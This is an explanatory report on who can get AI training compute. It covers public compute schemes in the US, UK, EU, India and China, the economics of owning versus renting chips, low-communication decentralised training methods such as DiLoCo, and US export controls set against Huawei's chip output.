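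Many of the chips are old. In January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed about 1,360 chips of the H100 generation on five machines, the largest with 608. They also listed about 900 A100s and 472 V100s, which date from 2017. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, estimated in *The NAIRR Pilot* that the early pilot's combined speed was equal to roughly 5,000 H100s. The projects together received about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, likely enough to train GPT-3.5 once but only 3% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, call the scheme valuable but far too small for the country's researchers.

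By April 2025 NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and approved 350, according to *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025). These figures probably understate demand, because reviewers can cut the amount a project gets and researchers seldom ask for what they know they can't have. Canada has a better measure of demand. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) received 702 applications for time on its national machines and awarded, on average, 84% of the ordinary processor time requested but only 31% of the GPU time.

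In September 2026 the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The NAIRR pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators by then (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The money pays for a portal, training and user support, not more chips. NAIRR still has no permanent status in law, though senators reintroduced a bill this year to give it one (MeriTalk, *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*).

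Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) uses government-funded machines. The biggest is Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Each GH200 combines an H100-generation GPU with an ordinary processor. Cambridge has Dawn, with 1,024 Intel GPUs, and a newer machine, Zenith. The government expects to have spent about £350 million on Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030, and has promised another £1 billion to expand the scheme's capacity twentyfold by then.

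UKRI, the UK's national research funder, offered 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI in its *AI open access call* (2026). Awards ranged from 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours, which is large by academic standards. The total would cover 160 of the smallest awards or five of the largest. Companies could apply as well as universities, but the free computing could make up at most 35–70% of a company's project cost, depending on the company's size and the type of research. Applicants scored one another's proposals, and UKRI planned to choose partly at random among the good ones, which suggests it expected more good proposals than it had hours for.

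An award of 1.4 million GPU-hours is worth about $4 million at November's H100 rental price. It covers 160 chips for a full year. At 40% utilisation, they would do 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4. That is plenty for adapting an open-weight model or training a specialised scientific one. The government can pause a project when it needs the machine for urgent work.

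### Europe's factories and gigafactories

The European Union shares supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), with a budget of about €7 billion for 2021–2027. Researchers and public bodies can use the machines free, as can companies that agree to publish their results, according to Nagar and Eaves. Nineteen of these computing centres are now "AI factories", with staff and services for AI users. JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200s and is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

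In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories". According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, four must start with at least as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory has now, and later triple that capacity. The other three would start with about twice as many processors as that factory and grow to at least four times as many. If that factory is JUPITER, the three largest would end up with around 96,000 chips each.

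The Commission advertises up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from investors for AI gigafactories, The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports. But only about €1 billion is committed, and the chips will still be American, according to Stan (2026), *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. In the first building phase, the EU would give up to €100 million to each of four projects and up to €200 million to each of three others, which also totals €1 billion. The second phase would add as much as €4 billion, and member states are supposed to match the EU's contribution.

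Private consortia will own the gigafactories. EuroHPC JU and 18 countries will buy computing time from them, so Europe is moving from owning machines towards renting them on long contracts.

### California, India and China

California's CalCompute has no chips, budget or users yet. A law signed in September 2025 calls for a public cloud platform, preferably within the University of California, but the law takes effect only if the legislature provides money. *What Is CalCompute?*, from a coalition campaigning for the scheme, explains that a 14-member group must first deliver a plan by 1 January 2027. The state's register showed no plan filed by August.

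About 20 community college districts and university campuses in California already share AI computing over the state's educational fibre network, according to CalMatters' *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). They use it mainly to run open-weight models.

India has a large scheme despite a much smaller budget per person. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about ₹10,400 crore, or roughly $1.2 billion, over five years. Private cloud companies own the chips and offer them through a government marketplace, and the state pays up to 40% of the bill for researchers, students, start-ups and public bodies. By late 2025 the marketplace had about 38,000 chips from several manufacturers, at an average price of under a dollar an hour.

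India also concentrates its computing support more than Britain does. It gave Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, 4,096 H100s for six months to train a language model. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, thirteen times the largest award in the British call. A concentrated grant can produce a sizeable model, but it leaves less for everyone else if it goes to the wrong team. The IndiaAI chips are spread among many companies' data centres, so the total of 38,000 is a poor guide to the largest training run India could do.

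China's government treats computing more like a public utility. Nagar and Eaves describe a national network, begun in 2021, that links data centres and supercomputers so that researchers and companies can pay for time on them. Chinese cities have also opened more than 30 computing centres of their own.

### How long a frontier run would take on a public machine

The table uses the run-length formula to estimate how long a run would take on the largest machine or grant in each scheme, assuming that one team gets all the chips and reaches 40% utilisation. The GH200 has the same 16-bit speed as the H100, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. JUPITER's 24,000 GH200s therefore do 24,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10.4 million seconds, or 121 days.

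| Machine or grant | Chips | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP | Days for a GPT-4-sized run (2.1 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista, the largest H100-generation machine in NAIRR | 608 | 4,759 | 999 |
| Sarvam's grant in India | 4,096 | 706 | 148 |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 531 | 112 |
| JUPITER, Europe | 24,000 | 121 | 25 |

Only JUPITER could finish the larger run within nine months, which is roughly the longest a training run can sensibly take. The run would occupy the whole machine for four months, shutting out every other user, and a team new to training at this scale would probably take longer. Vista would need 13 years. Yet Isambard-AI could in principle repeat GPT-4's training run in under four months, so public machines can produce models that would have been at the frontier in 2023.

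The European Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which opened in February 2026, will fund a single project to train a frontier model (EuroHPC JU, 2026). A finished gigafactory with 96,000 Rubins would complete a 10²⁶ run in about a week, at the same utilisation and in 16-bit arithmetic. By the time those chips are running, though, leading developers will have moved on to larger runs.

### Years to buy, two years to age

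Governments take longer to buy a machine than Nvidia takes to replace a chip, which is about two years. The NSF awarded a $457 million computing facility to a Texas-led group in July 2024 and expected it to open in the 2027 fiscal year. In 2026, Britain announced a £750 million supercomputer. *Expression of Interest* (2026), from the science ministry, DSIT, gives early 2028 for the first part and the 2029–30 financial year for the full service. In July the ministry was still looking for a site.

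Europe announced its gigafactory plan in February 2025 and originally set a bidding deadline of 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists deadlines of 3 December and 4 February. Winners have up to 18 months after signing contracts to start operating, so the first site is unlikely to open much before late 2028.

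A long wait is expensive if the buyer has to pick the chip at the start. Epoch AI estimates that peak performance per dollar rises 49% a year. At that rate, a contract that fixes the chip and its price two years before delivery buys about 45% of the peak performance the same money would buy on the delivery date. Britain plans to spread its purchases to limit this loss. It will commit £150 million early to new kinds of inference chip, spend £250 million later on more specialised hardware, and use the remaining £350 million for established makers' hardware and the data centre.

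But the split also means that most of the hardware money goes to chips for generating text. At $1.30 to the pound and Morgan Stanley's figure of $7.8 million per Rubin rack, even the whole £350 million would buy only about 4,200 GPUs. In 16-bit arithmetic, those would match about 17,000 H100s, or three times Isambard-AI, but the £350 million also has to pay for the building.

Old chips can also prove a good purchase. At November's H100 rent of $2.95 an hour, renting all of Isambard-AI for a year would cost about $140 million, or £108 million. That is nearly a third of what the government expects to spend on both Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030. Buyers who waited for a better chip ran into the memory shortage. A machine's age matters most to groups that need to keep up with the frontier, while a biologist training a model on protein data mainly needs the chips to be available.

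### Owning chips or buying cloud time

The case for owning depends on how much of the time the scheduler can keep the chips assigned. Take a university that bought H100s in 2025, at about $52,400 each with a share of the server and network, and keeps them for five years:

- The purchase comes to $1.20 per hour ($52,400 ÷ 43,800 hours).
- Electricity and operations add about $0.32, for a total of $1.52.
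- At the October 2025 rent of $1.70, owning is cheaper only if the chips are in use more than 89% of the time.
- At November 2026's $2.95, it is cheaper above 51%.

A busy university cluster can easily exceed 51%, since its queue rarely empties. The low figures from Microsoft's cluster measure how hard assigned chips work, so they don't weaken this point, because a renter would waste the same time. But the calculation leaves out the building and staff, which can be a large share of a small machine's cost. The University of Utah's Redtail cost about $50 million, including $15 million from the state. Utah News Dispatch's *University of Utah’s ‘AI supercomputer’ debuts among fastest systems in the world* (2026) reports that the university also provides engineers and training programmes to help people use it.

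A group that rents chips doesn't have to house or cool them, and renting suits uneven demand. Work that takes one week on 1,000 rented chips would take five weeks on 200 chips the group owned. In 2026, though, the group might not find 1,000 chips to rent.

Donated cloud time costs the public nothing, but the donor decides how long it lasts. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park gave NAIRR one million H100-hours, enough to run 114 chips for a year. In slides from January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed cloud contributions from Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "on pause". They don't explain the pauses, but rising demand from paying customers gives companies a reason to donate less.

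Some researchers also want independence from the companies they study. Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit EleutherAI, told Marketplace that companies may avoid publishing work that could invite regulation or lawsuits. Her group trained its own models to study how to stop a model giving bioweapon instructions, because outsiders can't examine the inner workings of commercial ones. EleutherAI still runs partly on donated cloud services, though. Hanna Hajishirzi of the University of Washington thinks the United States needs new public machines and probably subsidies for commercial ones.

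Colleges face a similar choice over the models they offer students. California State University signed contracts with OpenAI worth roughly $56 million through 2029, while the state's community colleges want $21 million next year for a system built on open-weight models. Supporters of the open-weight system told CalMatters that it would cost less, keep student data in-house and stop a vendor from changing a model halfway through an experiment. A University of California spokesman replied that OpenAI's models are more advanced and don't require campuses to build large data centres. UC San Diego, which has gone furthest with its own system, offers both kinds of model, because the open-weight ones are good enough for most people but some computer scientists need the commercial ones.

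## Can scattered chips be pooled into one training run?

Most public machines are far too small for a frontier run. Connecting them over the internet, along with spare chips in offices, homes and rented data centers, could let them do more. But ordinary training sends far more data between chips than the internet can carry.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Copies of a model that train in parallel must combine their corrections after every step, with one correction for each parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 16-bit numbers, the corrections take up 200 GB, or 1,600 gigabits. Sending them once over a 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s) line takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. A whole step in a data centre can take less than a second, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026).

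Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 training steps. At 27 minutes per step, the transfers alone would take 12 years. Epoch AI calculates that training V3's 671 billion parameters in 32-bit numbers over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

Ordinary training also stops whenever one machine stops. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Meta could restart from a saved copy of the model each time, but a run on borrowed computers that come and go every few minutes would make little progress between restarts.

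### DiLoCo step by step

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in which sites exchange data only once every few hundred steps. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe the procedure:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps with an ordinary optimiser, the rule that turns corrections into new parameters. In the main experiments H was 500.
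3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends only this net change.
4. An outer optimiser averages the changes from all the sites and uses the result to update the shared starting copy.
5. Every site receives the updated copy and begins again.

With k sites, where θ stands for the parameters and θᵢ for site i's parameters after its H steps, the update is:

Δ = (1/k) × [(θ_old − θ₁) + … + (θ_old − θₖ)]

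θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

The simplest outer optimiser subtracts Δ from θ_old, which is equivalent to averaging the sites' models. Douillard and colleagues got much better results with Nesterov momentum, which also uses earlier values of Δ to take larger steps in directions that recur.

Each site now sends one update every H steps instead of one every step, so traffic falls 500-fold when H is 500. In the 100-billion-parameter example, the total transfer time falls from 12 years to about nine days. But if each step takes four seconds, a site computes for 33 minutes and then exchanges data for 27, so its chips sit idle almost half the time.

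Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on eight sites with a model of 150 million parameters. It reached a perplexity (lower means better text prediction) of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of ordinary training with the same number of steps and the same amount of computation. The models in the study were tiny, however, with at most 400 million parameters.

Using more sites also lowers model quality. Epoch AI estimates from later experiments that going from one site to eight lowers it as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster to train an equally good model. Nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 sites, so this is a very rough guess.

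### Smaller updates and less waiting

Later methods make each update smaller by rounding the changes to 8 or 4 bits, or by sending only the largest ones. Each site adds most of what it didn't send to its next update, so small changes usually arrive late instead of being lost.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used SparseLoCo, a method that combines all of these. From every 4,096 numbers, it sends the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That takes 896 bits, compared with 131,072 bits to send all 4,096 in 32-bit format, a 146-fold reduction. The 27-minute transfer would take 22 seconds.

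Streaming DiLoCo lets sites keep training while they synchronize the model one piece at a time. According to Epoch AI, it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training when the sites exchange 4-bit numbers.

Sites in both versions still have to keep pace with one another. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects parameter changes from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for slower ones, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. If a site fails, the others carry on, and the failed site can copy the current parameters when it returns.

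Pluralis Research, a company that develops training over the internet, splits the model as well as the training text among participants. Each participant holds only a few layers and passes its intermediate results to whoever holds the next ones, so a consumer GPU can help train a model that wouldn't fit in its memory. Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis compress those results about a hundredfold to send them over the internet.

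### What people have trained over the internet

In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, using DiLoCo on up to 14 machines with eight H100s each. The machines spent about 8 minutes exchanging data for every 38 minutes of computing. Nous Research followed with Consilience, which has 40 billion parameters. Both companies accepted only participants they had approved.

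In 2025 Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines for INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run on an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Most of the machines only generated attempts at tasks, which can be done over slow connections, and they could use copies of the model that were a few training steps out of date. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the training.

Anyone with at least eight B200s could join the training run for Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues published in March 2026. A blockchain, a shared public ledger, tracked the participants and their rewards. To guard against faulty or dishonest work, a validator checked whether a sample of the submitted changes improved the model's text predictions. At least 70 participants contributed in total. On average, 24 were submitting changes at any time, and the run used the changes from 17 of them.

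Pluralis trained a smaller model, Pluralis-8B, over 40 days in 2026 on 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. The next table compares these runs with two models similar in size to Covenant-72B but trained in ordinary clusters. Training compute is calculated as six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested all the models the same way.

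| Model | Training | Parameters, billion | Tokens, trillion | Compute, FLOP | MMLU, % | HellaSwag, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 10 | 1.0 | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Consilience | internet | 40 | 1.2 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| Pluralis-8B | internet | 8.6 | 0.5 | 2.6 × 10²² | – | – |
| K2 (LLM360) | one cluster | 65 | 1.4 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 |
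| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | one cluster | 70 | 2.0 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B is about as good as the two centrally trained models and used somewhat less compute. That is a big improvement on the earlier internet runs. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the three models were trained on different data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of pooling. Pluralis made a cleaner comparison by training a reference model in one place, and its internet run did only slightly worse.

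None of these runs is close to the frontier. Training Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much compute as training Covenant-72B and nearly 20,000 times as much as training Pluralis-8B. The machines in the Pluralis run processed a total of 170,000 tokens a second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations they could perform at peak speed. Their combined peak speed was therefore about 40 PFLOPS, the same as 40 H100s. They were 63% as efficient as a central cluster, so about 25 H100s in one room could have done the same work.

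Participants in the Covenant run probably also needed much faster connections than an ordinary household has. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took an average of 70 seconds per round, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. But they also say each participant had to download about 2 GB from each of up to 19 others, which would take about ten minutes at that speed. At 500 *megabytes* per second it would take about 75 seconds, so they may have mixed up the units.

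0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes Covenant's claim to the largest run. It said in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over 1 Gb/s connections. Parameter count alone doesn't settle which run was larger, because compute also depends on the amount of training text, and the company gave no token count there. It said it had begun training the model again in public and would release the results.

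### One company, several data centres

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes volunteers training a model over the internet from hyperscalers training one across their own data centres. A hyperscaler can lay or lease fibre between its sites. A 10,000 Gb/s connection would carry the 200 GB in 0.16 seconds, so the company could synchronise at every step or every few steps and wouldn't need DiLoCo.

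Electricity is the main reason to split a training run across sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that it is hard to find five gigawatts of power in one place but easier to find one gigawatt in each of five places.

Nvidia tested training across two data centres with Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters. It trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in one data centre, then on about 1,500 in each of two data centres roughly 1,000 km apart. The split system ran at over 96% of the single-site speed. This is Nvidia's own measurement, and 3,072 GPUs is small compared with a frontier cluster, but 1,000 km is a serious test of distance.

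Google DeepMind has shown that slower connections can also work. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gb/s. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. Models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on the team's benchmark tests, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained ones. The team calculated that, with eight data centres, the method would need 0.84 Gb/s instead of 198 Gb/s.

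Decoupling also reduces the time lost to hardware failures. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, which means a failure about every 26 seconds. Eight decoupled groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop its failed chips and continue. The quality tests covered models of up to 9 billion parameters, far below frontier size, but the method compared better with ordinary training as models grew, which is encouraging for larger runs.

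Google has been connecting sites for some time. SemiAnalysis describes one group of its data centres in Ohio and another around Iowa and Nebraska. The Iowa and Nebraska group has three sites about 15 miles from one another and a fourth about 50 miles away, and Google is upgrading them with high-bandwidth fibre. Connected sites make a shared run possible but don't prove that one has happened. Owning all the sites doesn't guarantee a shared run either, as SpaceX has had trouble joining Colossus 1 to two nearby campuses.

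Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first, since these avoid the extra engineering that a distributed run requires.

### Faster chips and the same line

Newer chips finish their local steps sooner, but the connection between sites is no faster, so they spend a larger share of each round waiting for the exchange. The next table starts from Covenant's 20 minutes of computing per round and keeps the model, the number of steps and the connection fixed. It shows how much newer chips speed up the whole run if the exchange takes 70 seconds, as Lidin and colleagues report, or ten minutes, as it would on a slower connection.

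| Chip speed | Run speed, 70-second exchange | Run speed, 10-minute exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 2.4 |

A good connection between sites preserves most of the benefit of faster chips, but with a poor one, chips that are eight times as fast make the run only 2.4 times as fast. Sites could do more training steps between exchanges, though this makes the model somewhat worse.

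Overlapping communication with computing helps more. A ten-minute exchange in the background adds no time unless the local steps take less than ten minutes. But this only postpones the problem, because developers with faster chips also want to train larger models. Epoch AI estimated the limit for INTELLECT-1, assuming that computing power grows with the square of model size. A model n times as large takes n times as long to send, while the computing time between exchanges falls by a factor of n^0.7. INTELLECT-1 computed for about five times as long as it communicated, so perfect overlap would allow a model only about 2.7 times as large on the same connection.

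New chips also weaken the reason for pooling. The participants in Covenant-72B together did about 7 × 10¹⁶ useful FLOP/s, based on the batch sizes that Lidin and colleagues give. One Rubin rack running at 40% of its 16-bit peak speed does 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so it could repeat the run in about seven weeks without internet traffic or validators.

Pooling makes older chips more useful. Douillard, Rush and colleagues combined two generations of TPU in one run, with four groups of each, and the slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest. The decoupled method kept all the chips busy without reducing quality, while a synchronised version left chips idle 16% of the time. The test was small, with a 2-billion-parameter model, but it suggests that an owner with several generations of hardware could train on all of it, provided each group contains only one kind of chip.

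An owner can also add idle chips partway through a run. In another of the team's experiments, extra groups of chips were available for half of the computation used to train a 2-billion-parameter model. Quadrupling the chips during those periods cut the training time by 38%, compared with 20% for conventional training.

### How far pooling could grow

Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs pooled over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training compute had grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, pooled runs would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years. Regulators have reason to watch this because many proposed AI rules assume that large training runs happen in a few big data centres.

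Epoch AI doubts that pooled training runs will catch up with frontier runs this decade, mainly because participants would need so many chips. It used two earlier projects to estimate how large a pool could get. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A hundred days at that speed gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's training run. Bitcoin's machines and buildings are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, several times the size of Grok 4's.

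Neither Folding@home nor Bitcoin mining is a very close comparison to pooled training. Folding@home's volunteers worked on separate pieces of a problem and didn't have to exchange results every few minutes. Bitcoin miners are paid in a currency they can sell easily, while a pooled model may never earn anything.

From these examples, Epoch AI estimates that pooled runs could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as they did in 2025, and that rapid growth could last another three to six years. But at Epoch AI's own growth rate of 20-fold a year, pooled runs would reach even the 5,000-fold upper estimate in under three years.

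Growth in 2026 has been much slower than the trend. Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled pretraining runs of 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Growing 20-fold from there would have produced a run of around 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, but Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³.

The chip shortage may be part of the reason. Epoch AI noted that a significant share of the world's AI chips could be idle for long periods. But anyone with eight B200s could rent them out for about $76 an hour in November 2026. A pooled project has to match that price, persuade owners to give up the income, or find chips that nobody wants to rent.

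## How do export controls and Chinese chips change who can train?

Chinese companies make some of the strongest open-weight models, but American law keeps them from buying Nvidia's best chips. The United States first restricted exports of Nvidia's high-end chips to China in August 2022, and the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued wider rules that October. Chinese developers have since relied on older Nvidia chips, Chinese chips, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for those rentals too.

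### What the rules measure

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bits per number. The H100 and the H200 both score 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. If a chip's score varies by number format, BIS uses the highest. A company needs a licence to sell China any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a threshold just below the score of the A100, released in 2020.

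Until January 2026, BIS refused these licences by default. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), it now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s, which include the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay American orders, and its shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American users. An independent American laboratory must also test samples. The US charges a 25% tariff on H200s that pass through the country on their way to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

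The November rule covers computing time as well as chips. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so a developer probably can't avoid the limit by pooling several small sites. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

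The table applies both limits to three generations of Nvidia chip.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Case-by-case review for China | Chips that reach 12 million TPP | Their combined 16-bit speed, PFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 16,000 | 4.8 | yes | 750 | 750 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 40,000 | 8 | no | 300 | 750 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 19.2 | no | 86 | 343 |

The export limit stays at 21,000 TPP while Nvidia's chips improve, so the best chip China may buy falls further behind. A Blackwell has 2.5 times the TPP of an H200, and a Rubin has almost nine times.

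The limit on renting gets stricter with Rubin. An operator can rent a Chinese company one Rubin rack, which has about 10 million TPP, but not two. Most of that TPP comes from Rubin's 8-bit and 4-bit speed, so a customer that trains in 16 bits gets less than half as much useful computation under the limit as it would from H200s. Even 750 H200s running for nine months at 40% utilisation would do only about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the estimate for GPT-4.

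Chipmakers can also design a chip to fit under a fixed limit. The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that had fast links as well as high speed, so Nvidia could sell China the H800, whose links were slower. BIS dropped the link test a year later. The January 2026 rule prevents this by covering only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it.

### What has been shipped

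American chipmakers have received approval to sell about 880,000 chips, including H200s and MI325Xs, to Chinese buyers, according to congressional records described in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). But *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July, although Washington had licensed more buyers.

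The Chinese government was part of the reason, because it restricts H200 imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Reuters reported that several large internet companies later had about 10,000 each, enough to do a GPT-4-sized training run in about two months.

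Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Hong Kong counts as China under American export law, so a licensed seller can deliver there without the chips crossing Beijing's import barrier. But the number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended in October, which would pay for about 90,000 chips at the H100's 2025 price of $26,000. Either the count is too high or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales.

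On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments and left them out of its forecasts. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Blackwell and Rubin remain barred, so Nvidia's legal sales of its main training chips to China have ended for now.

### Huawei's weaker chips and larger clusters

Huawei makes China's leading accelerators, the Ascend line. Its 910C has a peak 16-bit speed of about 0.8 PFLOPS, a little below the H100's, and 128 GB of memory. Huawei's roadmap listed the newer 950PR at 1 PFLOPS in 8-bit precision, half the H100's 8-bit speed. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in June 2026 that the 950PR still lagged the H100. He said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

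Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips with optical links and reaches about 300 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, compared with 180 for a Blackwell GB200 rack. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Huawei system drew 3.9 times as much power as the rack, or about 2.3 times as much per operation. Huawei has also announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips and a claimed 8 exaFLOPS at 8-bit precision. Six or seven Rubin racks, with fewer than 500 GPUs, have the same peak speed.

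The extra power adds little to the cost of a training run. Matching 100,000 H100s takes about 333 CloudMatrix systems with 128,000 chips, which together draw 186 megawatts. Blackwell racks with the same peak speed would draw about 80 megawatts. Over a 29-day run, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference comes to about $6 million on a run that costs around $100 million, if both systems reach the same utilisation. A Chinese developer with access to enough electricity can accept that, but getting 128,000 chips is harder.

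### How many chips China can make

Two things limit Chinese chip output. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's processors, can't get the most advanced chipmaking machines because of American and allied controls, and it remains at the 7-nanometre generation. Rubin is two generations ahead, at 3 nanometres. Huawei also can't get enough HBM, most of which comes from South Korean and American companies.

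Epoch AI thinks HBM is the tighter limit in the near term. It estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even using stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese HBM alone, that figure could stay around 1% through 2028. The memory gap should narrow by 2030, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to still be three to four years behind Nvidia's.

Other estimates are similar. The Institute for Progress, a think tank cited by Feith, expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, or 1–2% of American output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes deliberately very generous assumptions, including that Huawei will make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output would still fall relative to Nvidia's, from 4% to 2%.

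These small shares still amount to many chips. Even 62,000 B300s have roughly the same peak 8-bit speed as 150,000 H100s, which would be enough for the 29-day run if one developer had them all. But Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others have to split them, and developers need most of their compute for experiments and for serving users.

Huawei expects to earn about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter alone was nearly ten times that. Cambricon, the best-known smaller Chinese maker, planned to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, Bloomberg reported in December 2025. That plan may have been optimistic. Cambricon's best chips depend on SMIC's 7-nanometre lines, and only about a fifth of the dies worked.

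### Which chips trained the Chinese models

Developers have disclosed little about the chips they train on. DeepSeek said it trained V3, its 2024 model, on 2,048 H800s. Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image entirely on Huawei hardware, but GLM-Image is an image generator, which needs far less compute than a frontier language model. Tom's Hardware attributes Huawei's rising sales partly to DeepSeek V4, which suggests that companies want to run the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but not that DeepSeek trained it on them.

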